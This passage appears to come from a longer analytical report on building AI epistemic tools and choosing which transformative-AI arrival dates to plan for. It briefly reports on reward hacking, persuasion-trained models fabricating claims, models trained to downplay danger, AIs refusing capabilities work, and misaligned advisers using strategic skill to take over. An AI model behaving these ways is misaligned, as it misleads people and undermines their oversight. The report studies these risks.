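Even so, a modest contribution might not slow the company much. If it moved one percentage point of its computing power from capabilities research to epistemic tools, its AI researchers and their experiments would have about 1.6% less. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be about 1.6% slower, a loss of roughly three days over six months, ignoring compounding. Nobody has estimated whether one percentage point would be enough to build good tools. If it is, the main obstacle during a takeoff would be getting the company's leaders to care, which is easier to work on beforehand.

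Builders outside AI companies would also be using weaker models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while its best released model scored 179.4. Finnveden suggested starting epistemic projects inside AI companies, or at least consulting the companies so that outside teams might later get privileged access to their models.

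Money could buy better answers as well as better tools. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep doing better on a task as they use more computing power, even far beyond the most they used per task in training. If forecasting works like this, a company could get better forecasts than a ministry from the same model by spending more on each question.

Proposals to slow AI down could free some computing power. Larsen and Dean want companies to limit the share of computing power they use for capabilities research and move the rest to customers and other research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company partway through this shift, other research gets 11% instead of 4%. People who want epistemic tools could ask for part of that increase. It isn't obvious whether training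 a better forecaster counts as capabilities research, so auditors would have to decide.

The same proposal would make promises easier to check, because companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic has described computing power as among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. There is also some sign that a leading company will give up speed for other goals. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

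### When waiting goes wrong

A very fast takeoff could leave too little time for this strategy. Suppose superintelligence arrives six months after AI takes over AI research. In that time, a company spends two months deciding to build a tool, AI builds it in two weeks, and officials take three months to trust it. The officials would then have two weeks left to use it. Building the tool faster would give them at most two more weeks.

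A tool built in a hurry could also have flaws that nobody notices. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden use the term "epistemic misalignment" for cases where a powerful tool steers people away from the truth because its developers optimised it for the wrong thing. According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's post, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can lead a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. An AI-built tool might also have many automated graders, and people would have little time to check them for flaws during a takeoff.

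If progress stalls, a team that puts off building a tool until AI can do it might wait until 2035, leaving people without it for eight years. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden are fairly confident that several highly useful applications could be built with today's models. They don't recommend waiting until tools are trivially easy to build, and where adoption is the main obstacle, they want people to use early versions now.

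The best reply to both worries is that much of the preparation is useful however fast AI progresses.

| Preparation | Why do it now? | If takeoff starts in 2027 | If progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with recorded answers | People must make the forecasts before the events | Helps AI-built forecasters learn quickly | Helps train and compare today's forecasters |
| Models with old cut-off dates | Developers must choose date order before training | Allows quick tests of long-range methods | Allows the same tests, with less hurry |
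| Records of researchers' discussions | Nobody can record a past meeting | Gives AI examples of how people do the work | Helps train new researchers |
| Experiments on how AI advice affects people | A one-year forecast takes a year to check | Only the shorter experiments finish in time | Improves the design of current tools |
| Promises of computing power | Companies may be less willing once a race begins | Pays for tools when building is fastest | Has little effect until automation arrives |

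The reply is more convincing for data than for promises. Researchers can use a good set of forecasts for years, but a company's leaders can abandon a promise just when computing power becomes most valuable. Data also has to reach someone who can use it. A team with 100,000 forecasts but no access to a strong model or interested officials won't improve any decisions during a takeoff.

A builder can reduce that risk by combining preparation with a small working tool. For example, a team could run a basic forecasting service for a few officials in 2027 and record every forecast, its outcome and, if the officials ignored it, their reasons. The officials would have some help if takeoff came early, and the team would have several years of unusually good data if it came late.

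## The case for AI that helps with philosophy and strategy

AI for philosophy will probably mature slowly, because philosophers can't find out which of their methods work by recording predictions and outcomes, as forecasters can. No future event will settle whether a digital mind deserves rights, for example. The rule that short timelines favour quick tools would therefore put AI for philosophy near the bottom of the list, but if transformative AI comes early, the decisions that need good philosophy will come early too.

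One philosophical question AI could help with is how to treat digital minds. Forethought points out that people could err by handing the universe over to AI systems that aren't conscious or by mistreating systems that are. Another question is which values to entrench in AI systems and institutions that will be hard to change later. Philosophers have nearly two decades to work on these questions if takeoff starts in 2045, but if it starts in 2027, a few busy people may settle them without realizing it.

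### Which questions can wait?

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that most philosophical questions can wait. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He notes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and that a mistake is disastrous only if it sends the world permanently down the wrong path. He suggests first building AI systems that don't go rogue, which takes little philosophy because killing everyone or lying about one's motives is obviously bad. People could then use those systems to work on harder questions, such as how to govern space colonisation.

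Progress might be quick at that point. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), argues that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so it wouldn't have to wait for laboratories or factories. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein.)

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Suppose an official asks an AI adviser whether to approve a new model. The adviser can tell that she will say yes if it starts with the benefits and no if it starts with the risks. It can't solve this by asking her which order she prefers, because her answer may depend on how it asks. Researchers will face the same problem with the AI systems they use for alignment research, so they need those systems to handle it well from the start.

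Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy eventually. He worries more about whether it will use that ability, but thinks getting the ability early could also matter. His argument gives someone with short timelines a reason to work on a narrow part of philosophy now, such as manipulation and honesty, and to keep other decisions reversible until better help is available.

### The ground truth problem

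Even a narrow part of this work is hard to teach. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden note in their Forethought article that people are bad at judging, in the moment, whether an idea has clarified something or merely satisfied them.

Suppose a user wonders whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical copies of an AI system. An AI tells her that only the "pattern" matters, so nothing is lost while the other copy exists. This may have cleared up her confusion, or it may have given her a neat word that leaves the confusion unresolved, but she feels she understands either way. If developers train the AI on ratings from users like her, they reward whatever produces that feeling. With enough training, the AI could become very persuasive without getting closer to the truth.

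Experiments on easier subjects suggest the worry is realistic. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating, a 48% increase. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. On questions meant to test political neutrality, for example, its use of weasel words rose by about 9.8%.

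Rewarding persuasion directly has a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to shift a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, one model's average effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one set of tests, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. No sensible developer would train a philosophy tool this way on purpose, but users may rate an argument highly because it persuaded them, so training on their ratings could push in the same direction.

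In these experiments, researchers could at least check the claims against facts. Carlsmith thinks philosophy is even harder to evaluate than other work that depends on judgement. Researchers can test a method for predicting the distant future on shorter forecasts. If they have a method for ethics, they can compare its answers with what philosophers now agree on, but the philosophers may be wrong.

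### Untested remedies

One remedy is better training data. Carlsmith wants examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, especially from people applying a principle to a new case they actually face, because academic papers mostly contain general theory. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is an early attempt to test how well models judge such reasoning. It describes a typical failure in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much. It also suggests that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, a skill philosophers need.

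Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" to get beyond the limits of human raters. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Recognising a great philosopher's work as good is easier than matching it, but nobody knows how far up the ladder this remains true.

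The first rung of the ladder already looks unreliable. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition and another repaired the definition, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. The definitions got longer but no more accurate. An AI judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did, although its verdicts on individual examples agreed moderately well with theirs. The experiment didn't test the ladder itself, but the ladder depends on AI judges that are at least as discerning as the people they replace. Otherwise, small errors in one generation may grow in the next. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, also doubts that repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

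Self-play, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend, also needs a way to tell who is right. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a judge has to decide who wins a philosophical debate, and a player can win by misleading the judge.

Carl Shulman has suggested using questions with known answers to choose a way of reasoning. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different habits of thought, such as putting more weight on intuitions or on simplicity. They would see which AI did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog finds this plan arguably the most promising, but admits that good ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which success in physics wouldn't reveal. The plan also comes too late to help people decide whether to build the first superintelligent AI, since it starts with several.

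Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't predict when. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say they have no clear picture of how to solve the ground truth problem. A builder who expects takeoff in 2027 has little reason to count on any of these methods being ready by then.

### Advisers that might recommend a pause

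If AI can't become good at philosophy in time, its strategic advice might help people gain more time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, had hoped that aligned AI could become good enough at philosophy to guide people through the transition. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), he suggested making AI better at strategy instead, because that goal may be too hard to reach.

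Dai imagines AI systems that are near human level, reasonably well aligned and very good at high-level strategy. They might realise that they aren't good enough at alignment or philosophy to build their successors safely. They would then explain this to people and help them arrange a global pause in recursive self-improvement. Dai thinks strategy may be significantly easier to teach than philosophy, because the goal is clearer and developers can build on the simpler kinds of strategy that AI already learns. He accepts that feedback on high-level strategy is also sparse.

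Other writers had suggested that AI systems should refuse to do research that makes AI more capable. Dai doubts this would work, because a company could treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. An AI adviser could instead persuade people, which doesn't require defying anyone.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the proposal for a knowledge commons, describes how advice could spread. People would have to trust their AI advisers, the advisers would have to deserve that trust, and advisers to rival groups would need enough common ground to trust each other's reasoning. In one of his scenarios, people around the world learn from their advisers that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Each person knows that everyone else is getting similar advice, so private worry becomes a public demand to stop. In another, rival governments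 receive the same analysis of their situation, along with suggestions for hardware and institutions that would let them check on each other.

Goldhaber insists that nobody should train an adviser to recommend a pause. Rivals would have no reason to trust such an adviser, and an honest one might conclude that a pause would be a mistake.

### Would anyone listen?

One objection is that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea. A reply to Dai's post says they lack the ability to coordinate the world. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) supports this. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Advisers might therefore do more good by designing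 an agreement that rivals can verify than by repeating that AI is dangerous.

Timing is another difficulty. A sceptical reader of Dai's post sees no reason why AI wouldn't "just breeze past" the level at which it could give this advice. Governments could compare the advice of several systems and negotiate if takeoff lasts several years, but if it lasts six months, they might have only weeks between the first convincing warning and the arrival of AI they can no longer control. Another reader thinks ordinary reasoning might be enough, because a chatbot could recommend slowing down on the grounds that experts disagree dramatically about the danger. Such a warning could come earlier, but it would add little to what people can already read.

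AI companies also have an incentive to train their models to play down the danger, as Goldhaber and a commenter on Dai's post point out. Forethought's flip test could help detect this. A tester could ask a model whether its own developer should pause, then ask the same question about a rival. But a model that played down the danger equally for every company would pass.

The most serious risk is that the advisers are misaligned. Dai warns that better strategy would then make it easier for them to take over. Even with aligned advisers, he sees a tension between good judgement and accepting human correction, because an AI that accepts correction would often have to take it from people who are wrong about very important matters (*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*).

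Dai's more recent writing makes his proposal look harder to carry out. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) lists human flaws that he thinks AI assistance may not fix, including overrating one's own competence at strategy and falling for plausible philosophical arguments. These flaws could lead someone in power to ignore a good adviser or follow a bad one. A critic of the essay replies that coordination is mainly a political problem and can't wait for people to improve themselves.

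Checking an adviser's reasoning may not be feasible either. Dai compares a philosophical problem to a tree of arguments and counterarguments that grows exponentially. If every argument has three plausible replies, ten rounds produce nearly 90,000 arguments. AI could write them all quickly, but no minister could read them, and Dai expects that many people would be tempted to let AI draw the conclusion.

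### When a tool moves the date

If advisers brought about a pause, the usual way of comparing tools would no longer work. The coverage model uses a fixed probability for each scenario, but a successful adviser would change those probabilities.

The earlier forecast gave a 70% chance of the critical period starting in year 1, 20% in year 5 and 10% in year 15. If a project to build good advisers shifted 10 percentage points of probability from year 1 to year 5, the value of the forecasting service would fall from 0.70 to 0.60, while the reliability record would rise from 0.30 to 0.40, and the data and evaluations from 0.55 to 0.60. Someone who scored the advisers only by how long people used them would miss these gains. The delay could also give researchers more time to work on philosophy.

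A tool can also make transformative AI arrive sooner, an objection Dai has put to Goldhaber. AI systems currently need far more data than people do to learn something, so developers give them enormous amounts. This works for games, mathematics and programming, but much less well for philosophy and long-term strategy, where good data and feedback are scarce. If good judgement in those fields requires AI that learns as efficiently as a person, a team that built such AI would have made AI more capable in general. Transformative AI might then arrive before anyone had used the better judgement.

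Goldhaber agrees that judgement won't outpace general capabilities by default. He sees two ways to improve it without changing how efficiently AI learns. Developers could invest heavily in data and feedback on reasoning about messy questions, though he had no ready examples. They could also surround existing models with "meta-systems", such as structured debate or shared stores of evidence, that get better judgement out of them. He thinks meta-systems are less likely to make the models themselves more capable, and he hopes FLF's competition for AI-built knowledge bases will produce prototypes.

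His reply shows that the two goals can diverge, but not by how much. A debate system that reliably improved answers about ethics might also improve answers about which AI experiment to run next, and its developer could then train the next model on those better answers.

### Is the benefit worth the lost time?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt offer a test for such cases in the appendices to Forethought's paper. Some applications, such as automated negotiation, have little to do with the core of AI progress. They might shorten timelines slightly by attracting investment, or lengthen them by drawing talent away from other AI work. The net effect is probably very small, so builders can judge these applications mainly on their other merits.

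When an application could noticeably speed up AI, the test compares the expected benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and transformative AI came later as a result. That extra preparation might include safety research, new laws or wider use of other epistemic tools.

Suppose work on strategic advisers would bring transformative AI forward by one month, but might also lead to a two-year pause. Counting only time, the project breaks even if the chance of a pause is 1 in 24, or about 4%. At 10%, it gains an average of 1.4 months. At 2%, it loses about half a month, and the advisers would have to be valuable in other ways to make up for the loss.

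A month of pause just before superintelligence might be worth several months of pause now, because researchers could study the systems that worry them. But Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. A pause with that effect would count against the project, however long it lasted.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect one answer to satisfy everyone, because people disagree about how bad shorter timelines would be. They also expect that forgoing useful applications will do more harm as AI shapes more of what matters in the world. A shared store of evidence would pass their test on most views, since it would probably do little to speed up AI research. A method that let AI learn good judgement from scarce data would be much harder to justify, because every AI company would want to use it for everything else.

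## Which arrival dates to plan for

Few builders can noticeably change when transformative AI arrives, so most can only choose which possible dates to prepare for. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but the other periods have a combined probability of 65%. Ord, who gives this breakdown in his essay for Forethought, thinks it would clearly be a mistake to plan only for the next term.

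A builder's work may also do more good if AI arrives at a less likely date. Suppose a team's work would matter three times as much if AI arrived in the current term as in the next. Multiplying each term's probability by how much the work would matter gives 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 for the current term and 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 for the next, so the team should mostly prepare for the current one.

People have argued about the probabilities for years but paid much less attention to leverage. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) collects the main arguments about it. The paper is about AI safety work, but most of the arguments also apply to epistemic tools.

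### Reasons to favour early dates

If transformative AI arrives early, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them will count for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a simple model of this for AI safety, a decade before his work on epistemic tools. Nobody knew how hard the problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 person-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more person-year depends on how much work there will be altogether:

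value of early work relative to late work = relative probability × relative foresight × relative scarcity of work

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. By their medians, AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. But people could aim their work 1.5 times as well at the earlier period. The problem would also get a tenth as much work in total if AI came then, which would make each unit of work ten times as valuable. On these figures, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

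Only five people estimated the scarcity of work, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4, work on late AI is about twice as valuable as work on early AI (the result is 0.46). The calculation also assumes that today's work doesn't attract more work. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that it makes the whole field grow, work on late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable. The original assumption fits a forecasting service for a few officials fairly well, but the growth assumption is closer for a knowledge commons that keeps attracting contributors.

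Delaney next argues that the near future is easier to predict. A team building for 2028, unlike one building for 2040, can probably name the companies, officials and kinds of AI model that will matter. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called the difficulty of predicting further ahead nearsightedness, and thought that specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Experts in a survey he cited gave roughly human-level AI even odds of arriving by 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, only 12 years away, so work done now should lose less of its value by being early.

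Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI arrives early, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it arrives late, with a 3% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 2.1, so nearly three quarters of the total risk comes from early arrival, even though it is less likely.

Finally, a team that prepares for early AI has time to change its plans if it turns out to be wrong, but a team that prepares for late AI may not. Delaney accepts that preparing for early AI doesn't work for everything, since nobody can build a community in a hurry at the end.

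### Reasons to favour later dates

More time allows resources to grow. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Forethought's note on short timelines reports that the effective altruism community, from which much of this work comes, has grown by 10–25% a year. At 15%, it would have four times its present resources after a decade. But the community might also die out or drift from its original aims.

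Some work has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Even with twice the staff, a team running a reliability record has to set grading rules before it can publish grades, and publish grades before it can earn a reputation for fairness.

If AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, people will also understand more, because they will have had another 8 to 18 years to research subjects such as philosophy and the design of institutions, with help from AI at about today's level. The politics could improve too. Delaney mentions that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI might do better to plan for a later government.

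Pessimists have a further reason to plan for late arrival dates. If catastrophe is nearly certain when AI arrives early, an extra team may make almost no difference, but it could matter a lot if AI arrives later and the odds are closer to even. So the danger of early AI is a reason to focus on it only if people have a decent chance of preventing that danger.

The arguments for early dates seem a bit stronger to Delaney, who suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of a forecast, meaning the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. In Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, that date was around the start of 2029. In Ord's, it falls between 2031 and 2038. The rule is easy to follow, but Delaney himself calls it very simplistic, and it gives the same date for a three-month project as for a ten-year one.

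### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought note, think the best date depends on what a project is meant to achieve. They separate two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

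They give better societal epistemics as an example of trajectory impact, alongside preventing people from using AI to stage coups. Trajectory impact favours planning for late dates, because an improvement to the future is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late. Many plans for preventing a takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which is harder when capabilities jump quickly. The one good argument they see on the other side is that today's models learn from human text and so understand human values well, and whatever replaces them by 2045 might not.

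Taylor and MacAskill aren't sure whether people could improve the future more or less if AI came late. People would know more and have more money, but the people now working on AI safety would probably have less influence over AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people doing trajectory work plan for dates such as 2045.

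The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how well the future would go without one, since it could still go badly for other reasons. To account for this, each author estimated the chances of clearing four further hurdles and multiplied them together. The estimates below assume that AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| Chance of … (assuming no takeover and success on the rows above) | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
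|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people having good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
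| Value of the future, where 1 is the best achievable | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Both authors rate a 2035 arrival highest. If AI arrives in 2027, a small group could easily seize power during a fast takeoff. By 2045, China is much more likely to lead, and both authors think extreme concentration of power is more likely under its government.

Taylor's figure for 2035 is about 1.3 times the one for 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and MacAskill's is about 1.5 times (0.068 ÷ 0.044). If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut risk there by more than about 1.3 points (using Taylor's figures) or 1.5 points (using MacAskill's). The authors find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would meet this condition. Funders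 probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With a slower takeoff, they might be able to spend the money on AI researchers.

The estimates are fragile, as the authors stress. They had expected late dates to look best, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. If 2027 had the same figures as 2035 in those two rows, the ratios would drop to 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor's result for 2045 also seems to contain an arithmetic slip, since the four figures multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, but this doesn't change the order. The two authors agree on the order, but this is only weak evidence because they are colleagues who discussed the arguments.

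### Tools that do both

Epistemic tools don't fit neatly under trajectory impact. Finnveden's hope that better forecasts would prevent "unforced errors" is a hope about takeover, while a more honest public debate would mostly improve the future after AI. For work with both effects, Taylor and MacAskill count the improvement at the new, higher probability of avoiding a takeover:

total gain = cut in takeover risk × old value of the future + rise in value × new probability of avoiding a takeover

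The example below uses Taylor's 0.21 and 0.27. The other inputs are made up, including a 70% chance of avoiding a takeover if AI research is automated in 2027 and an 85% chance if it is automated in 2035. The example assumes that each tool is ready in time and that the forecasting service does less to prevent a takeover in the 2035 case, because more people will be working on the problem by then.

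| Tool | Date | Cut in takeover risk | Rise in value of the future | Total gain, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting service inside AI companies | 2027 | 1 point | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| Forecasting service inside AI companies | 2035 | 0.5 points | 0.002 | 3.1 |
| Public reliability record | 2027 | 0.2 points | 0.006 | 4.6 |
| Public reliability record | 2035 | 0.1 points | 0.006 | 5.4 |

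The forecasting service has slightly more leverage in 2027, and the record has more in 2035. But with MacAskill's lower values for the future, the service would also have slightly more leverage in 2035 (2.05, compared with 1.86 in 2027), because preventing a takeover is worth less if the future it saves is likely to be worse. So builders who agree about timelines and about what a tool does could still aim it at different dates because one is more optimistic about life after AI.

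These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about whether a tool will be ready in time. A reliability record that isn't ready for a 2027 arrival has no value in that scenario, however much leverage it would have had.

### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Given this uncertainty, Ord recommends preparing for the whole range of dates. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly all the well-informed people who disagree are wrong, and many of those people have broad distributions.

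A broad forecast makes slow projects look better than many people assume. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from first plan to real effect on the world. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. He thinks it can still be the right choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

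If a slow project has a probability *q* of arriving too late, and a quick one is certain to be in time, the slow project must do 1/(1 − *q*) times as much good to break even, if it arrives in time. That is 1.25 times as much at Ord's 20%, twice as much at 50%, and five times as much at 80%. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a probability well above Ord's for a five-year project. A slow project that would do ten times as much good is still the better choice at 80%, but it is hard to know that it really would do that much. Ord also acknowledges that work on early dates is more valuable because it is neglected, which sometimes matters more than the risk of being late.

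Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, while individuals specialise in whatever they are well placed to do. Similarly, a town near a volcano that might erupt next year or in a decade needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, but different people can do the two jobs. Someone who can influence an AI company as an adviser should do so now, while someone who could build a respected public institution over ten years should still pursue it.

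Cotton-Barratt's logarithm is a reason for this arrangement because each person who starts preparing for one arrival date makes the next person slightly less useful there. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists may give it too much, but he isn't sure because nobody knows everything they are working on.

### Greenblatt's reply

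In a comment under Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He gave early dates a fairly high probability and thought they offered more leverage, for much the same reasons as Delaney. He added that people may think more clearly about a concrete situation close at hand.

His most useful argument is that work aimed at short timelines should remain fairly useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines would probably be less useful if AI comes early. If he is right, a team that prepares for 2028 doesn't lose much if AI arrives later.

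For epistemic tools this is only partly true, because some things that matter if AI arrives late aren't by-products of preparing for an early arrival. A forecasting service built for officials in 2027 would leave behind recorded forecasts and officials who know how to use them, which would still be useful in 2037 even though the software would be obsolete. But a field that built only quick services would reach 2037 without a public record that people had trusted for ten years. Preparing for a late arrival also transfers poorly to an early one, as Greenblatt says, because a half-built knowledge commons would be little help during a takeoff in 2028.

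Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should aim to improve the future after AI, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He doubted both claims but was very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill count societal epistemics as this kind of work, so the objection applies more to collective epistemics tools than to most AI safety work.

### How big should the bonus for early dates be?

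The weights of 3, 1 and 1/3 for early, middle and late dates come from Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*. Trevor Levin, who wrote it, applies them to Greenblatt's rough view of when the important decisions about AI will be made, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | With Levin's weights (3, 1, 1, 1/3) | With milder weights (2, 1, 1, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
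| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 32% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 21% |

This result depends almost entirely on Levin's weights, which move the years after 2036 from most important to least important. But he adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder whose staff write the blog. He thinks the arguments for a larger bonus are about as good as those for a smaller one.

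That is a fair reason to use *some* bonus, since a weight of 1 everywhere is also a guess, but not to reject a project that loses narrowly under these particular weights. With the milder weights in the last column, decisions after 2032 get 42% of the total instead of 32%, and a builder would have less reason to give up on a slow project.

Levin distinguishes preparation that is useful in many possible futures from research aimed directly at a late scenario. In Multiplier's example, a master's degree stays useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at a late scenario loses more of its value because it depends on guesses about what AI development will look like by then. By the same reasoning, a public record of graded predictions is a better long-term bet than software designed for the chatbots or social networks someone expects in 2038.

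### What to start now and what to leave

One reader of Delaney's post asked for a table comparing particular interventions, including AI tools for epistemics, across different timelines. The version below rates how much an extra team starting now might contribute if transformative AI arrived in each period. The ratings are rough judgements based on both readiness and leverage.

| Work | By 2028 | 2029–2035 | After 2035 | When to start |
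|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models for bias and flattery | High | Medium | Low | Now |
| Forecasting service for a few officials | High | Medium | Low | Now, on a small scale |
| Recorded forecasts and experiments on AI advice | Medium | High | Medium | Now |
| Grading rules and early grades for a reliability record | Low | High | High | Now |
| Small pilots of a knowledge commons | Low | Medium | High | Now, if they are cheap |
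| Polished software for the record or the commons | Low | Medium | Medium | Once AI makes it cheap |
| Broad questions in philosophy, such as the ethics of space settlement | Low | Low | High | Mostly later |

No row rates high in every period. The tests and the forecasting service are urgent because they lose most of their value if they aren't ready in time for an early takeoff. The recorded forecasts and the grading rules are also urgent, because more money or better AI later can't make up for years lost by starting late.

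Ord's July interview supports starting early on anything that depends on trust. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. It might lack the relationships and experience that senior roles need, and he guesses that gaining them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. An AI system that suddenly offered to grade politicians' honesty would have the same problem, however good its judgement. If earlier grading had built up a record, the system could use a method that people already accepted.

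Software can often wait, because AI will probably make it cheaper to build. Much of the work on questions that people don't need to settle during takeoff can also wait. As Carlsmith argues, manipulation and honesty in AI advisers are exceptions that need urgent work.

If a funder had money for ten people and followed Levin's weights, about four would prepare for decisions before 2029, four for 2029–2036 and one for later, with one left over from rounding. The milder weights would give three, five and two. The two plans differ much less than the arguments between people with short and long timelines might suggest. A team of three can't split up this way, so it should pick the row that fits its skills and contacts, after checking how many others have already picked it.

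People who build these tools also take a risk if they publicly commit to one date. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without incident, critics will dismiss those who named that year, even if they only meant that early arrival was possible. Forecasting services and fact-checkers depend on a reputation for calibration, so being known for a failed prediction would hurt their makers more than most people.

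### Signs that should change the mix

*Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most timeline updates don't matter to people with a strong plan, and that a plan which changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile. That is good advice about monthly updates, but it is less convincing for a project that takes four years to be adopted, because a three-year shift in the expected arrival date can turn it from the best option into a useless one.

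The most prominent signs of progress are also easy to misread. Wiblin reviews several of them, as of July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete half the time had been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before mid-2024. But at that 50% level, by METR's rule of thumb, AI always succeeds at about a third of the tasks, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest. Giving it more attempts helps only with the middle group. Task length is also based on how long people who are new to the code take, and an employee who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth as long.

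Revenue growth is an even noisier sign. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year, and if the most recent trend had continued, it would have matched world GDP in early 2028. But Wiblin points out that these rates are averages over very short periods. A builder who cancelled a long project because of them would be relying on a few months of sales.

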